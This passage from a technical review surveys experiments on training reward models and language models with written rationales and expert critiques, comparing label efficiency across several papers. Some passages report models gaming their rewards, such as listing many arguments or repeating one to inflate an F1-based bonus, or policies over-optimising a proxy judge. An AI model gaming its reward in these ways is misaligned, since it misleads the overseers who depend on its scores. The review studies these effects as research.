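Brevity does not fully explain RDPO's advantage. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which can adjust for length, RDPO beat DPO with both Mistral and Llama-3-8B, even though their answers were almost equally long. RDPO models also scored slightly higher than DPO models on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, with 35.7% against 34.9% after training on Orca and 33.1% against 31.5% after training on UltraFeedback. When the team added rationales to ORPO, a related method that does not use the starting model as a reference, the new version won 55% of comparisons with the original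 and lost 43%.

### Reasons that contradict each other

Mistral's rationales were only guesses at the annotators' reasons. Just and colleagues print two of them, one general and one detailed, which they requested separately for a pair of Orca responses to a question about organs that secrete hormones. According to the general rationale, the winning response answers directly while the losing one "goes into excessive detail". According to the detailed rationale, the winner explains the hormones in detail while the loser fails to name any. The two descriptions contradict each other, so at least one must be wrong.

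Mistral models trained on either kind of rationale still beat DPO, so the method can work even when some of the reasons are false. General rationales worked with less data, perhaps because the same few themes, such as clarity and directness, recur across many pairs. They were also more reliable. With another model, Zephyr-7B, detailed rationales did no better than DPO at any setting of $\gamma$ from 1 to 10, winning 48% to 51% of comparisons, while general ones won 55% to 58%.

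Rationales from Llama-3-8B and the smaller Phi-3-Mini helped Mistral about as much as its own did. RDPO is therefore unlikely to work by copying a stronger model, though such copying could still explain the results of Song and colleagues.

To test whether the rationales' content mattered, the team shuffled the detailed ones so that each pair got a rationale written for another pair. The resulting model won less than 1% of comparisons against a model trained on the original rationales. The team also negated the general rationales, and the model trained on those won 10% of its comparisons and lost 87%.

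Both tests compare bad reasons with good ones, and neither includes a model trained without reasons, so they can't show directly that bad reasons are worse than plain DPO. They probably are, since DPO won roughly 40% of its comparisons with RDPO, far more than the 1% and 10% won by the models trained on bad reasons. But when the loss puts so much weight on imitation, training on text unrelated to the input would damage almost any model. The tests also don't show whether the benefit requires reasons at all. A useful control would replace each rationale with relevant text that explains nothing, such as a summary of the preferred response.

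### Machine-written critiques for reward models

*Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (2024) added machine-written critiques to the preference data for reward models. Without critiques, a reward model built on LLaMA-7B got 54.5% of 1,431 reasoning comparisons right. It got 69.9% right with critiques by Command R+, a strong model at the time, but only 43.1% with critiques by LLaMA2-7B-Chat, so poor critiques reduced accuracy.

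With good critiques, the smaller reward model did nearly as well as a 35-billion-parameter model, five times its size, which scored 71.8% without critiques. The improvement was uneven, and on safety comparisons Command R+'s critiques raised the smaller model's accuracy only from 60.0% to 60.3%. The results depended heavily on which model wrote the critiques, so part of the gain presumably came from the critic's own ability to judge reasoning.

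### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

Generative reward models write a critique before giving a verdict, and developers usually train them by reinforcement learning. The reward is 1 if the verdict on a pair matches the human label and 0 otherwise. This kind of reward works well for mathematics, where a model with faulty reasoning rarely reaches the correct answer. But a preference label has only two possible values, so a model that guesses earns the reward half the time, whatever its critique says.

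If the model finds the real reason in 40% of pairs and guesses in the rest, it will be right on 70% of pairs, and in 43% of those its critique will be unsound. Training rewards these critiques as much as the sound ones.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared models' critiques with ones written by people. The critique was flawed in 44% of correct verdicts from RM-R1, a 7-billion-parameter generative reward model, 34% of those from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 26% of those from Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one example, a model judged two answers about the causes of the French Revolution to be factually correct and picked the first for its structure. The annotator had picked the first because the second contained historical errors.

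### Rewarding the critique

The method in that paper, RM-NLHF, rewards the critique as well as the verdict. It uses HelpSteer3, a dataset in which annotators explained their preferences in writing. For each output the reward is

$$R=\begin{cases}-1 & \text{if the output has the wrong format,}\\ 0 & \text{if the verdict is wrong,}\\ 1+\lambda R_c & \text{if the verdict is right.}\end{cases}$$

$R_c$ is 1 if the model's critique is close enough to the annotator's and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the bonus. To measure closeness, GPT-5 mini extracts the main arguments from both critiques and calculates an F1 score for their overlap, which must exceed 0.5 for $R_c$ to be 1. For example, if the annotator made two main arguments and the model made three, matching one of the annotator's arguments gives an F1 of 0.4 and no bonus, while matching both gives 0.8, which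 is above the threshold.

The annotator's text makes critiques much easier to grade. Wang and colleagues checked 49 critiques by hand and had GPT-5 mini assess the same ones. The model agreed with the hand check on 24 when it worked from the prompt and responses alone, and on 42 when it compared each critique with the annotator's.

The bonus also provides a training signal when the label alone provides none. If all eight outputs for a pair reach the right verdict, each earns a reward of 1 without the bonus, so their advantages under GRPO are all zero. If four of them have sound critiques and $\lambda$ is 1, those four earn 2 and the others earn 1, which is 0.5 above and below the group's average. The version of GRPO used here divides these differences by the group's standard deviation, which is also 0.5, so the advantages are 1 and −1.

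Rewarding the model for matching the annotator's arguments also created new ways to exploit the reward. When the reward measured only how many of those arguments the model had found, the model learned to list a great many. An F1 reward penalises this, but late in training the model began repeating the same argument, so the team told GPT-5 mini to give repetition a score of zero.

### Pairs without a human critique

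Only 36,255 of the 164,062 labelled pairs in the full training set (22%) came with a human critique, all from HelpSteer3. For the other pairs, the team trained a second model, MetaRM, to predict the reward from the prompt, the two responses and the generated critique. MetaRM learns from the pairs with human critiques, where the true value of $R$ is available. On the other pairs, a wrong verdict still earns zero, and a right one earns 1 plus the bonus MetaRM predicts.

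MetaRM has to keep learning during training because the critiques it scores change as the generative reward model changes. The team tested this by hiding the human critiques for half of HelpSteer3. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 54.9% accuracy over seven benchmarks with a fixed MetaRM and 55.5% with a continually updated one. The updated version did about as well as using human critiques for every pair, at least on data of the same kind. MetaRM therefore halved the number of human critiques needed in that test, but did not reduce the number of labels.

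The method worked worse without MetaRM. When the team gave the bonus on the half of the data with human critiques and rewarded only the verdict on the other half, the Qwen model scored 53.5%, which was worse than ignoring the critiques altogether. The team attributes this to conflicting rewards. GRPO compares only outputs for the same pair, so higher rewards on one half can't explain the result by themselves. More likely, training on one half taught the model to argue carefully, while training on the other rewarded lucky guesses just as much. A project that adds reasons to only part of its data could do worse than one that adds none.

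The main experiment used all 164,062 pairs. The first two results columns in the table are for 7-billion-parameter models with the same labels and settings, and the third is for Skywork-Reward, an 8-billion-parameter scalar reward model.

| Benchmark (accuracy, %) | Verdict and critique rewarded | Verdict only | Scalar model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 73.8 | 71.3 | 79.5 |
| RewardBench 2 | 57.6 | 54.4 | 79.1 |
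| SCAN-HPD | 68.2 | 67.1 | 72.1 |
| HREF | 69.3 | 66.5 | 73.5 |
| LitBench | 65.8 | 65.4 | 65.9 |
| WQ-Arena | 54.2 | 53.1 | 57.4 |
| WPB | 55.2 | 53.3 | 53.2 |
| Average | 63.4 | 61.6 | 68.7 |

Rewarding critiques helped on every benchmark, by 0.4 to 3.2 points. The paper prints the average of the first column as 64.8%, but the seven scores average 63.4%, so the average gain is 1.9 points instead of 3.2. A version of MetaRM that also learned from pairs without human critiques averaged 63.3%, which is lower than 64.8% but practically the same as 63.4%, so the correction also affects another of the paper's conclusions.

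The scalar model did better overall, as did two others of its size, which averaged 65.7% and 67.7%. The models differed in base model and training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of writing a critique. It does suggest that, at this size, a developer who only wants accurate scores would gain more from choosing a good scalar model than from adding critiques to a generative one. Larger generative models did better, and RM-NLHF with 32 billion parameters averaged 73.0%, slightly above a 70-billion-parameter scalar model at 71.8%.

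A gain of 1.9 points had large effects when the reward models were used. In one test, they chose the best of eight programs written by another model for HumanEval+, a coding benchmark. The programs passed 77.1% of the time without selection, 75.0% when the verdict-only model chose, and 86.0% when RM-NLHF did. Choosing from more programs made the verdict-only model's results slightly worse, which resembles over-optimisation. In another test, a chatbot trained with RM-NLHF won 52% of comparisons against one trained with the verdict-only model and lost 39%, although its lead ranged from 5 to 23 points depending on which model judged.

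### Measuring agreement on reasons

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, measured how closely models' reasons match people's. They took 1,000 HelpSteer3 pairs and had GPT-5 split the annotators' comments into separate, specific points, between three and seven per pair. Each model under test then listed its five main reasons and gave a verdict. Another language model matched the two lists, giving each match a score from 0 to 1, with no reason used twice. If $S_k$ is the best total for pair $k$ and $n_k$ the number of human points, the *rationale consistency* over $N$ pairs is

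$$\mathrm{RC}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{S_k}{n_k}.$$

One pair consisted of two sets of advertisements for a game called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. The annotators made four points, including that the first set left out the game's name and exceeded the limit. OpenAI's o3 checked the lengths, identified the missing name and matched three of the four points, for a score of 0.75. The smaller o3-mini chose the same winner, but cited its emoji and clear labels, and scored zero.

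Across 19 leading models, the highest consistency was only about 0.4. Models with similar accuracy could differ widely in consistency, and o3-mini's was almost 50% lower than o3's. The measure seems stable, because replacing the model that matched the lists hardly changed the scores, and the models ranked similarly on another set of creative-writing pairs with other annotators.

A score of 0.4 is harder to interpret than the ranking. The lists of human points merge comments from several annotators, so one careful person might miss many of them too. The instructions for splitting the comments also limited the lists to problems and errors, so a model that justifies its choice by praising the winner gets little credit, even if an annotator had done the same.

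Wang and colleagues use "deceptive alignment" to mean a right verdict with wrong reasons. The models in their experiments have learned shortcuts that happen to produce the right label. In AI safety, the phrase usually means that a model behaves well during training to hide different goals, which these experiments don't involve.

### Multiplying the two rewards

Under RM-NLHF, a lucky guess still earns a reward of 1. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* makes the rule stricter by multiplying the reward for the verdict, which is 1 or 0, by a reward for the reasons:

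$$R=R_{\text{verdict}}\times\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k}P_k\,m_k .$$

Here $n$ is the number of human points, $m_k$ is 1 if the model's $k$-th reason matches one of them and 0 otherwise, and $P_k$ is the share of its first $k$ reasons that match. If there are four human points and the model's first and third reasons match, the sum is $1+\tfrac{2}{3}$, and the reward is 0.42 if the verdict is right. If the second and third reasons match instead, the reward is 0.29, so the model learns to put the important reasons first. If no reason matches, the reward is zero even when the verdict is right.

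The team trained two Qwen3 models on HelpSteer3, once with this reward and once with the verdict reward alone. They tested them on RM-Bench, which contains pairs with subtle differences, and JudgeBench, which contains difficult questions about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code.

| Model | Reward in training | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Verdict only | 83.6 | 70.0 |
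| Qwen3-14B | Verdict × reasons | 86.7 | 79.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Verdict only | 84.9 | 75.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Verdict × reasons | 87.1 | 82.0 |

These gains are larger than those of RM-NLHF, particularly on JudgeBench, where the larger model's accuracy on code rose from 76.2% to 95.2%. Two scalar models with 8 and 27 billion parameters scored 62.5% and 65.0% on JudgeBench. Generative models presumably do better there because the questions require working through a proof or a program, whereas many of the RM-NLHF benchmarks test general preferences, which a scalar model can learn well.

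During training, the two versions matched the human labels almost equally well, but their reasons diverged. Training on verdicts alone lowered rationale consistency from 0.25 to 0.21, while the combined reward raised it to 0.37. The share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62% with verdict-only training and fell to almost zero with the combined reward. Some of this contrast arises because the scoring rewards finding faults. The improvement also transferred poorly to creative writing, where the combined reward raised consistency only from 0.24 to 0.25, though verdict-only training lowered it to 0.17.

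A chatbot trained against the larger reward model nevertheless improved most at creative writing. On that part of Arena Hard v2, it scored 69.1% when trained with the combined reward and 62.0% with the verdict reward. On the hard prompts, the scores were 21.2% and 19.1%, and their error ranges overlapped. Wang and colleagues think that creative prompts often contain small requirements, such as a word limit, which a reward model misses unless it has learned to check for them.

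Neither *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* nor the other paper shows that the reasons had to come from people. Both use rewards that are finer-grained than a preference label, so grading against reasons written by a strong model might have produced similar gains.

### Training without the label

The experiments with human critiques give both models the same labels, so they are good evidence that text adds to labels, but they don't measure how many labels the text could save. Most of the apparent label saving in one comparison in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* came from differences other than the reasons, such as the base model. The paper's larger model averaged 84.6% over the two benchmarks after training on HelpSteer3, which supplied about 36,000 pairs to RM-NLHF. A rival system trained on more than a million preference and reasoning samples averaged 83.4%. But the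 verdict-only model, trained on the same HelpSteer3 data without reasons, reached 80.3%. The best evidence here for a label saving measured against the same model trained without reasons is still the rough factor of three from Just and colleagues.

Both teams also tried removing the verdict from the reward. Wang and colleagues trained a model on the reward for reasons alone. Nothing in that reward connected the reasons to the verdict, and the model learned to list good reasons and then give verdicts that didn't follow from them.

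The RM-NLHF team removed the labels from half of the pairs and used only MetaRM's predictions for those pairs. With the Qwen model, this worked as well as keeping the labels, averaging 55.8% against 55.5%. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the average fell from 63.6% to 61.4%, and accuracy on RewardBench 2 dropped from 52.0% to 35.6%. Even the Qwen result still depended on labels, because MetaRM had learned what a good output looks like from the labels and critiques on the other half. In all the versions that worked reliably, every pair kept its label, and the reasons changed how much a model could learn from it.

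## Expert critiques compared with full expert scoring

To show that critiques can replace scores, an experiment must compare a model trained without scores to one trained on the full set of scores. *Data-Efficient Alignment of Large Language Models with Human Feedback Through Natural Language* (Jin, Mehri and colleagues, 2023), an early attempt to train on a small number of critiques, did not make this comparison. Its dataset had 1,000 prompts with one response each, and the responses varied in quality. Annotators scored each response from 1 to 5, listed its good and bad points, and rewrote it. The researchers fine-tuned Falcon-40B, an open model, on this data to critique and revise responses by itself. When the model revised ChatGPT's answers to 80 questions, with GPT-4 as judge, its revisions had a win rate of 56.6% over the originals, rising to 65.9% after five rounds of revision.

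Jin and colleagues concluded that models learn more easily from detailed critiques than from pairwise comparisons, but they didn't train a model on comparisons. Besides a critique, each of their records contained a score and a complete rewritten answer, which is a demonstration. On 486 prompts, human judges gave the model trained with critiques only a 54.0% win rate over one trained on the original and rewritten responses alone. That second model had a 58.5% win rate over one trained on just the rewritten responses, so practice at revising seems to have mattered at least as much as the critiques. The gains levelled off at 600 to 800 records, which could mean that a few hundred critiques are enough or that the best performance the method can reach is low. We can't tell which without a fully labelled baseline.

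### The training loop

Ye and Benton built that baseline. They were interested in work that an expert can judge well but only in small quantities. They tested two tasks, both with a stronger language model in place of the human expert.

In the first task, Qwen3-8B wrote 1,000-word stories on 500 suggested topics. The expert, Claude Opus 4.1, wrote a detailed critique of a story and then scored it from 0 to 100. Its scores for the same story had a standard deviation of four to five points. In the second task, Claude Haiku 4.5 read AI alignment research proposals and planned the best first experiment for each, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. The roughly 300 training proposals came from two programmes for new alignment researchers.

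The fully scored baseline trained the policy directly on the expert's scores, with a new judgement for every output. The paper gives the number of judgements only as an order of magnitude, 100,000 per task, but its ratios for story writing imply closer to 150,000. The baseline raised the expert's average score for experiment plans by 18 points, less than half the 39-point gain for stories.

A cheap alternative to full expert scoring is a proxy reward model that grades in the expert's place. Ye and Benton built theirs from the same model as the policy and gave it the expert's grading instructions. On its own, the proxy recovered 8% of the performance gap for stories and 39% for experiment plans before over-optimisation set in. Their method repeats three steps to try to improve on this.

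1. Train the policy against the proxy. Stop when the expert's scores on a sample of outputs start to fall.
2. Collect new expert critiques of what the policy is writing now.
3. Update the proxy with these critiques and continue training the policy.

The team had to catch over-optimisation early because it was difficult to reverse. They also needed new critiques, because a proxy that has learned only from early stories misjudges later ones. In one test, Ye and Benton restarted the policy from scratch with fine-tuned proxies saved from different rounds. The proxies from the second and third rounds recovered the whole gap, but the one from the first round, which had learned only from the untrained model's stories, did not.

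### Changing the proxy's prompt

Rewriting the proxy's instructions is the least resource-intensive way to update it. In each round, a strong model read ten outputs, along with the expert's and the proxy's gradings, and wrote a rubric. For stories, it wrote 20 candidate rubrics, and the team kept the three whose gradings best matched the expert's.

Agreement here means correlation between the advantages that the expert and the proxy would assign. Because training follows the proxy's advantages, one small step changes the expert's average score by approximately

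$$\Delta J \approx \eta\;\mathbb{E}\big[A_{\text{expert}}\,A_{\text{proxy}}\big],$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. If the two advantages are positively correlated, the expert's score should rise. In practice it sometimes fell anyway. The approximation was usually too optimistic, perhaps because a policy can slip suddenly into incoherent or very long text.

Measuring this correlation required up to 800 scored stories per round, some reused from earlier rounds, and each check for over-optimisation required another 100. The rubric experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether researchers could do without scores.

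The table shows how much of the performance gap each approach recovered.

| Approach | Stories (Qwen3-8B) | Experiment plans (Haiku 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided proxy | 8% | 39% |
| GEPA, rewriting the policy's own prompt | none | 25% |
| Proxy with rubrics | up to 35% | about 35% |
| Proxy with graded examples for each task | about 35% | no improvement |
| Fine-tuned proxy, smallest budget | about 80% | 100% |
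| Fine-tuned proxy, largest budget | 100% | 100% |

Using rubrics helped with stories and took about 3,000 expert judgements, roughly a fiftieth as many as the baseline used. Almost all of the improvement came in the first round. After that, the proxy gave nearly every story a high score, and new rubrics didn't fix this.

For experiment plans, the paper's abstract reports 35% of the gap recovered with 30 times fewer expert judgements. But the proxy recovered 39% without rubrics, and it needed the expert only to decide when to stop. The rubrics therefore didn't help, though the difference of about 0.7 points on the expert's 100-point scale is too small to show that they did harm. Haiku 4.5 could presumably infer most of their content from the original instructions.

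Selecting stories for critique more carefully didn't help either. Ye and Benton asked for critiques of the stories where the proxy's repeated grades varied most, or where the proxy and expert disagreed most. With the resulting prompts, the proxy's grades matched the expert's no better than with prompts built from critiques of random stories.

### Fine-tuning the proxy

Fine-tuning worked much better. The simplest version trains the proxy to reproduce the expert's whole grading, including the critique, the deliberation about the score, and the score. This needs a large first batch of gradings, because training on too few made the proxy agree with the expert less than it had before training.

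For stories, the largest budget, 20,000 gradings at the start and 10,000 more after every 800 training steps, recovered the whole gap with about a third of the baseline's judgements. The smallest budget, 3,000 gradings and then 1,500 after every 500 steps, recovered about 80% with up to 20 times fewer judgements. An intermediate budget, three times the smallest, also recovered only about 80%. Ye and Benton attribute the intermediate result to training that became unstable in later rounds, and think better settings might have prevented this. For experiment plans, 3,000 gradings and then 1,500 after every 250 steps recovered the whole gap, and Ye and Benton put the reduction in judgements at tenfold.

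Among runs that matched the baseline, the label savings were threefold for stories and tenfold for experiment plans. The twentyfold saving came with a worse model. If the gain from preference comparisons grows with the square root of the log of their number, 80% of the gain from 150,000 comparisons would take only about 2,000, even without written critiques. That rule may not hold for training directly on scores, so the 80% result should be compared with a baseline that uses equally few scores and no critiques. In story writing, each training step used 64 stories, so the fully scored run would have used 7,500 judgements after about 117 steps.

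### Critiques without scores

All of those proxies learned from scores as well as critiques. To remove the scores, Ye and Benton used context distillation, which has three steps.

1. The proxy reads a story together with the expert's critique, and writes its own grading, including a score.
2. The team discards any grading that mentions the critique.
3. Fine-tuning teaches the proxy to write the remaining gradings from the story alone.

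If an expert comments that a story's ending contradicts its opening, the proxy, with that comment in its prompt, will probably give the story a lower score and explain why. After fine-tuning, it should detect such contradictions without an expert's comment. The expert never has to supply a score because the proxy derives one from the critique.

The team ran this experiment with the smallest story budget, once with the critique alone and once with the expert's deliberation and score added. Both versions recovered about 80% of the gap, so the expert's scores made no measurable difference to what the proxy learned. This is the closest any experiment in this literature comes to showing that text can replace scores.

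The result has two weaknesses: every story-writing run on a small or intermediate budget recovered about 80%, and instability limited at least some of them. If the same instability limited both versions, it could have hidden a benefit of the scores.

The other weakness is that the expert was a model, Claude Opus 4.1. It wrote its critique before choosing a score and was instructed to base the score on the critique, so the critique should contain most of what determined the score. A person may dislike a story first and look for reasons afterwards, in which case the score could contain information that the critique lacks. The proxy also had the expert's tastes in writing before it received any critiques, because their shared instructions describe a dislike of clichés and of explicit philosophical musing.

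### Scores without critiques

Ye and Benton also ran the opposite test, discarding the critiques and training a proxy on scores alone. They gave it as much data as the largest budget, starting with 20,000 scored stories, almost seven times as many as the critique-only proxy started with. It still led to over-optimisation within 200 steps in every round. Each update restored the proxy's agreement with the expert, but the agreement soon collapsed again. The proxy trained on full gradings went 800 steps between updates.

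Ye and Benton take this as evidence that the full text matters. It may, but the two proxies also produced their scores differently. The score-only proxy had a new output layer that turned the model's internal state directly into a number. It learned by regression with the Huber loss, which penalises large errors less than squared error does. The other proxy wrote a critique before its score, which the original model could already do, so it started with an existing ability to grade and could use more computation on each story. The team also used the same training settings for both, although settings that suit text may not suit regression.

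The team could have distinguished between these explanations by training a score-only proxy to write its own reasoning. The proxy would write several gradings of each story, and training would reward the ones whose scores came closest to the expert's. The missing critiques would be the likely cause if this proxy also failed within 200 steps, and the output layer would be the likely cause if it lasted longer.

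Other experiments suggest that the form of the output can matter a good deal, though results differ on which form works better. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) also studied story writing with Qwen3 models. Their judges learned only from labels showing which of two stories was better, without critiques. Some judges answered with a single letter, and others reasoned in writing first. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed set of stories, but when used to train policies, the single-letter judges produced the better policy in seven of eight matched comparisons.

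In the four best runs with those single-letter judges, the policy didn't peak until steps 420 to 460, near the end of training. By step 420 it had generated about 160,000 stories, whereas Ye and Benton's score-only proxy failed before its policy had written 13,000. The training algorithms differ too much for a direct comparison, but a judge can evidently avoid early failure without writing critiques.

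Raychev and colleagues are cautious about their ranking because the two kinds of judge were trained by different methods, and the model that rated the final stories was itself a single-letter judge from the same family. Another model compared 80 pairs of stories and chose the one from the single-letter judges' policies in 42, close to an even split.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, trained a scalar and a generative reward model on the same labelled preferences, starting from the same 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The generative model ranked responses much better, but most of its advantage disappeared when each was used to train a policy. The generative model also had access to human rationales in the data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using a generative rather than a scalar model. The team traced the problem to using the probability of the model's verdict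 as the reward. When they built the reward from rankings of the responses instead, the trained policy's score on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 35.8% to 41.3%. How a developer converts the same judgements into rewards can therefore affect how well they train a policy.

Written rationales don't guarantee robustness either. *Echo-N1* (2025), a project to train a companion chatbot, used generative reward models partly because scalar ones are prone to exploitation. But it also describes severe exploitation when leading language models, prompted but not fine-tuned, judged whether text sounded human.

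### How far the result extends

Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, on two tasks. Results varied a good deal between runs that used the same data but different random seeds. This variation is too small to explain the large differences, such as 35% versus 80% for stories, but it makes small differences uninterpretable.

They acknowledge that real experts' preferences are more complicated than a language model's. Experts also need more time. A twentieth of 150,000 judgements is still 7,500 critiques of 1,000-word stories, which would take 1,250 hours if a person needed ten minutes to read and criticise each one. A company with a pool of annotators could manage that, but the handful of specialists whose time the method is meant to save could not.

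### Getting more from labels alone

Savings of this size are also possible without text. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model at Google DeepMind using only choices between two responses. The choices came from a simulated rater, a reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback. With fewer than 20,000 choices, their method matched the win rate that standard training reached with 200,000.

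Asghari and colleagues changed three things about the standard method, which they call offline. That method collects all its choices on responses from the untrained model before training starts.

- *Continual updates.* The reward model and the policy both learn after every 64 choices, so new labels always concern the kind of response the policy is currently writing.
- *A nudge.* The training signal for a response is the predicted probability that it beats its rival, minus one half. The team adds a small positive constant to this. Without it, the policy improved for a while and then collapsed.
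- *Choice of pairs.* The policy writes 16 responses to each prompt, which make 120 possible pairs. A hundred small networks attached to the reward model each predict the winner of every pair, and the rater judges the pair on which their predictions vary most.

In one example, the task is to classify a comment about water in food as positive or negative. The responses "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." mean the same thing, so a choice between them gives the reward model almost no information about the right answer. The system would instead request a choice between "positive" and "Neutral."

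The abstract also says that a million labels chosen this way should match a billion used offline, a 1,000-fold saving. The team extrapolated this figure by fitting the curve $w(n) = 1-\tfrac12 (n/a)^{-b}$ to each method's results, where $w$ is the win rate after $n$ labels and $a$ and $b$ are constants. The experiments stopped at about 200,000 labels, so the offline curve has to hold for 5,000 times as many. Small errors in the fit would also change the projected saving considerably. It and the number of labels are related by a curve that rises from a 10-fold saving at 20,000 labels to 1,000-fold at a million. If the saving grew tenfold over that range instead of a hundredfold, it would be 100-fold at a million labels.

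Even the tenfold saving depends on the baseline. Offline training uses its whole budget on responses that the policy soon stops producing, and Ye and Benton's first-round proxy shows how much this can matter. Against a better baseline, choosing pairs carefully may add little. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared careful selection with random selection, both using new responses from the current policy. The careful method picked prompts on which the policy was uncertain, then pairs with a large difference in estimated reward. It did not consistently improve win rate, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. It did help prevent a collapse in general ability in the weakest model, Gemma-2B.

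*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) had more success with pairs of responses that might differ greatly in quality, drawn from the output of 30 models. With as little as a sixth of the labelled data, its datasets matched or beat those built by fixed rules. These studies use different selection rules, models and baselines, and their reductions in labelled data range from none to tenfold.

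Ye and Benton's fully scored baseline uses each expert score for a single update and then discards it, whereas a reward model can learn from the same score repeatedly and then score thousands of new stories. The threefold and tenfold reductions in expert judgements therefore combine the benefit of using a reward model with any benefit from the critiques. Ye and Benton's score-only proxy was meant to separate the two, but it had the untested output layer and none of the techniques that Asghari and colleagues used to keep training stable. A stronger label-only method might need no more expert judgements on the same two tasks than the critiques did.

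## Experiments that corrupt, reorder or replace the rationale

A rationale can improve a model for reasons unrelated to its meaning. It adds words for the model to predict, it may give the model more computation before it answers, and it can pass on the knowledge of a stronger model that wrote it. Researchers have tried to separate these effects by damaging rationales in different ways and measuring how much of the gain remains. Most of this work is on distillation, in which a small student model trains on text written by another, usually larger, model.

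### Rationales from a much larger model

Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, reported that training on rationales greatly reduced the amount of labelled data needed. They gave Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM about ten worked examples for each task and had it write a rationale for every training item. They then trained a 220-million-parameter T5 model to produce either the label or the rationale, depending on a prefix in its input, using the loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rationale}}$. After training, T5 produces only the label.

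On e-SNLI, the student model did better with rationales and an eighth of the labelled data than with all the labelled data and no rationales. With rationales, it needed a quarter of the data on ANLI, a harder test of the same kind, and about three quarters on commonsense questions and arithmetic problems. The saving on e-SNLI is so large because accuracy there changes little with more data. With all the data, rationales raised it only from 88.4% to 89.5%.

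PaLM had about 2,500 times as many parameters as the student, and the baseline was trained without its output. Copying a more accurate model can't explain every result, because the student outperformed PaLM on e-SNLI with 0.1% of the labelled data, about 550 examples. On other tasks, results depended on which model wrote the rationales. With rationales from GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion parameters, the student gained 4.6 points on ANLI and 0.4 on arithmetic, compared with 6.0 and 2.9 with PaLM's.

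Hsieh and colleagues also ran a fairer comparison, in which both students trained on PaLM's labels instead of human ones. The student that also trained on PaLM's rationales beat the other with only an eighth of the ANLI examples. The rationales therefore added useful information beyond the labels, but this could have been the reasoning itself or just additional knowledge from PaLM. The team didn't corrupt the rationales to test which it was.

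### What each control isolates

| Change to the rationale | What stays | What goes |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle its words | Vocabulary and length | Grammar and order |
| Use another item's rationale | Fluent text typical of the task | The connection to this item |
| Write a false rationale | Fluency and relevance | Truth |
| Use filler of equal length | Extra tokens and computation | All content |
| Move it after the label | All the training text | Any effect of the written text on the answer |

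A language model writes from left to right, so a rationale placed after the label can't alter the label, and the student can stop once it has answered. If the gain remains with this order, it must come from what the student learned in training and not from reasoning before it answers.

Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024), in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, tested several of these changes on three multiple-choice commonsense datasets. One question is whether a nerd or a bodybuilder is likely to pitch a baseball faster. Mistral-7B-Instruct wrote the rationales with access to the correct answers, and the student models were GPT-2, Phi-1.5 and Gemma-2B. The table shows percentage accuracy, averaged over the nine student-dataset pairs.

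| Text added to the label | Before the label | After the label |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.9 | 64.9 |
| Full rationale | 69.9 | 73.2 |
| Rationale with its words shuffled | 32.7 | 72.0 |
| The 15 most influential tokens | not tested | 74.2 |
| Those tokens, shuffled | not tested | 73.8 |
| 15 words similar to the answer | not tested | 64.8 |

Rationales helped student models more when placed after the label than before it, so the models didn't need to reason at test time. In that position, shuffling the rationale's words kept about 86% of the gain. Keeping only the 15 tokens that a standard method estimated had the most influence on the answer worked at least as well as using the full rationale, which averaged 36 tokens.

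The students needed the rationale's content but not its grammar. In the baseball example, the selected tokens include "strength", "throw" and "faster", which convey the reason in any order. Words chosen only for their similarity to the answer gave no gain. The selected tokens also repeat the answer's letter, B, which might help just by giving the label more weight in training. Training on rationales from other questions with the same answer would have tested this, but Wadhwa and colleagues didn't try it.

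When the rationale came before the label, shuffling it greatly lowered the students' scores. On the dataset with two options per question, they scored between 21% and 45%, below the 50% expected from guessing, so they must often have failed to give a valid answer. In a related test, students trained on rationales with most words masked often wrote mask symbols until they reached the length limit.

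### Extra tokens without content

Wadhwa and colleagues tested the computation hypothesis by putting meaningless placeholder tokens before the label. GPT-2 improved as the number of tokens rose to about 11, then levelled off and eventually got worse, and it never matched its performance with real rationales.

Larger models can benefit more from filler. In *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), a DeepSeek model's accuracy on an addition task rose from 54% to about 72% when 100 to 500 dots, numbers or letters separated the question from the answer. Filler placed before the question didn't help. A rationale written before the answer therefore needs to beat filler of the same length, not just an immediate answer.

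Meaningless text may also help during training. Shah, Cogill and colleagues (2025), in *Regularization Through Reasoning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to rate conversations for naturalness, completeness and relevance, using 10,000 machine-rated examples from each of six datasets. Adding machine-written explanations lowered the test loss in all 18 combinations of dataset and quality. But some kinds of random word sequences also helped, provided they shared vocabulary with the real explanations.

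Shah and colleagues attribute this to regularisation, meaning the extra text keeps the model from fitting its training labels too closely. The models trained on ratings alone often began to overfit after one pass through the data, so stopping their training at that point might have given some of the same benefit. The test loss also penalises overconfidence, so a lower loss doesn't necessarily mean more accurate ratings.

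### Reasoning from the wrong maze

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, replaced the reasoning for each problem with fluent reasoning about a different problem. Their models had to find a path through a maze on a 30-by-30 grid. The training text for each maze contained a log of A\*, a standard search algorithm, followed by a correct path. The log listed the cells the algorithm considered, with the length of the path to each one and an estimate of the distance left. In the swapped dataset, each maze kept its correct path but came with another maze's log.

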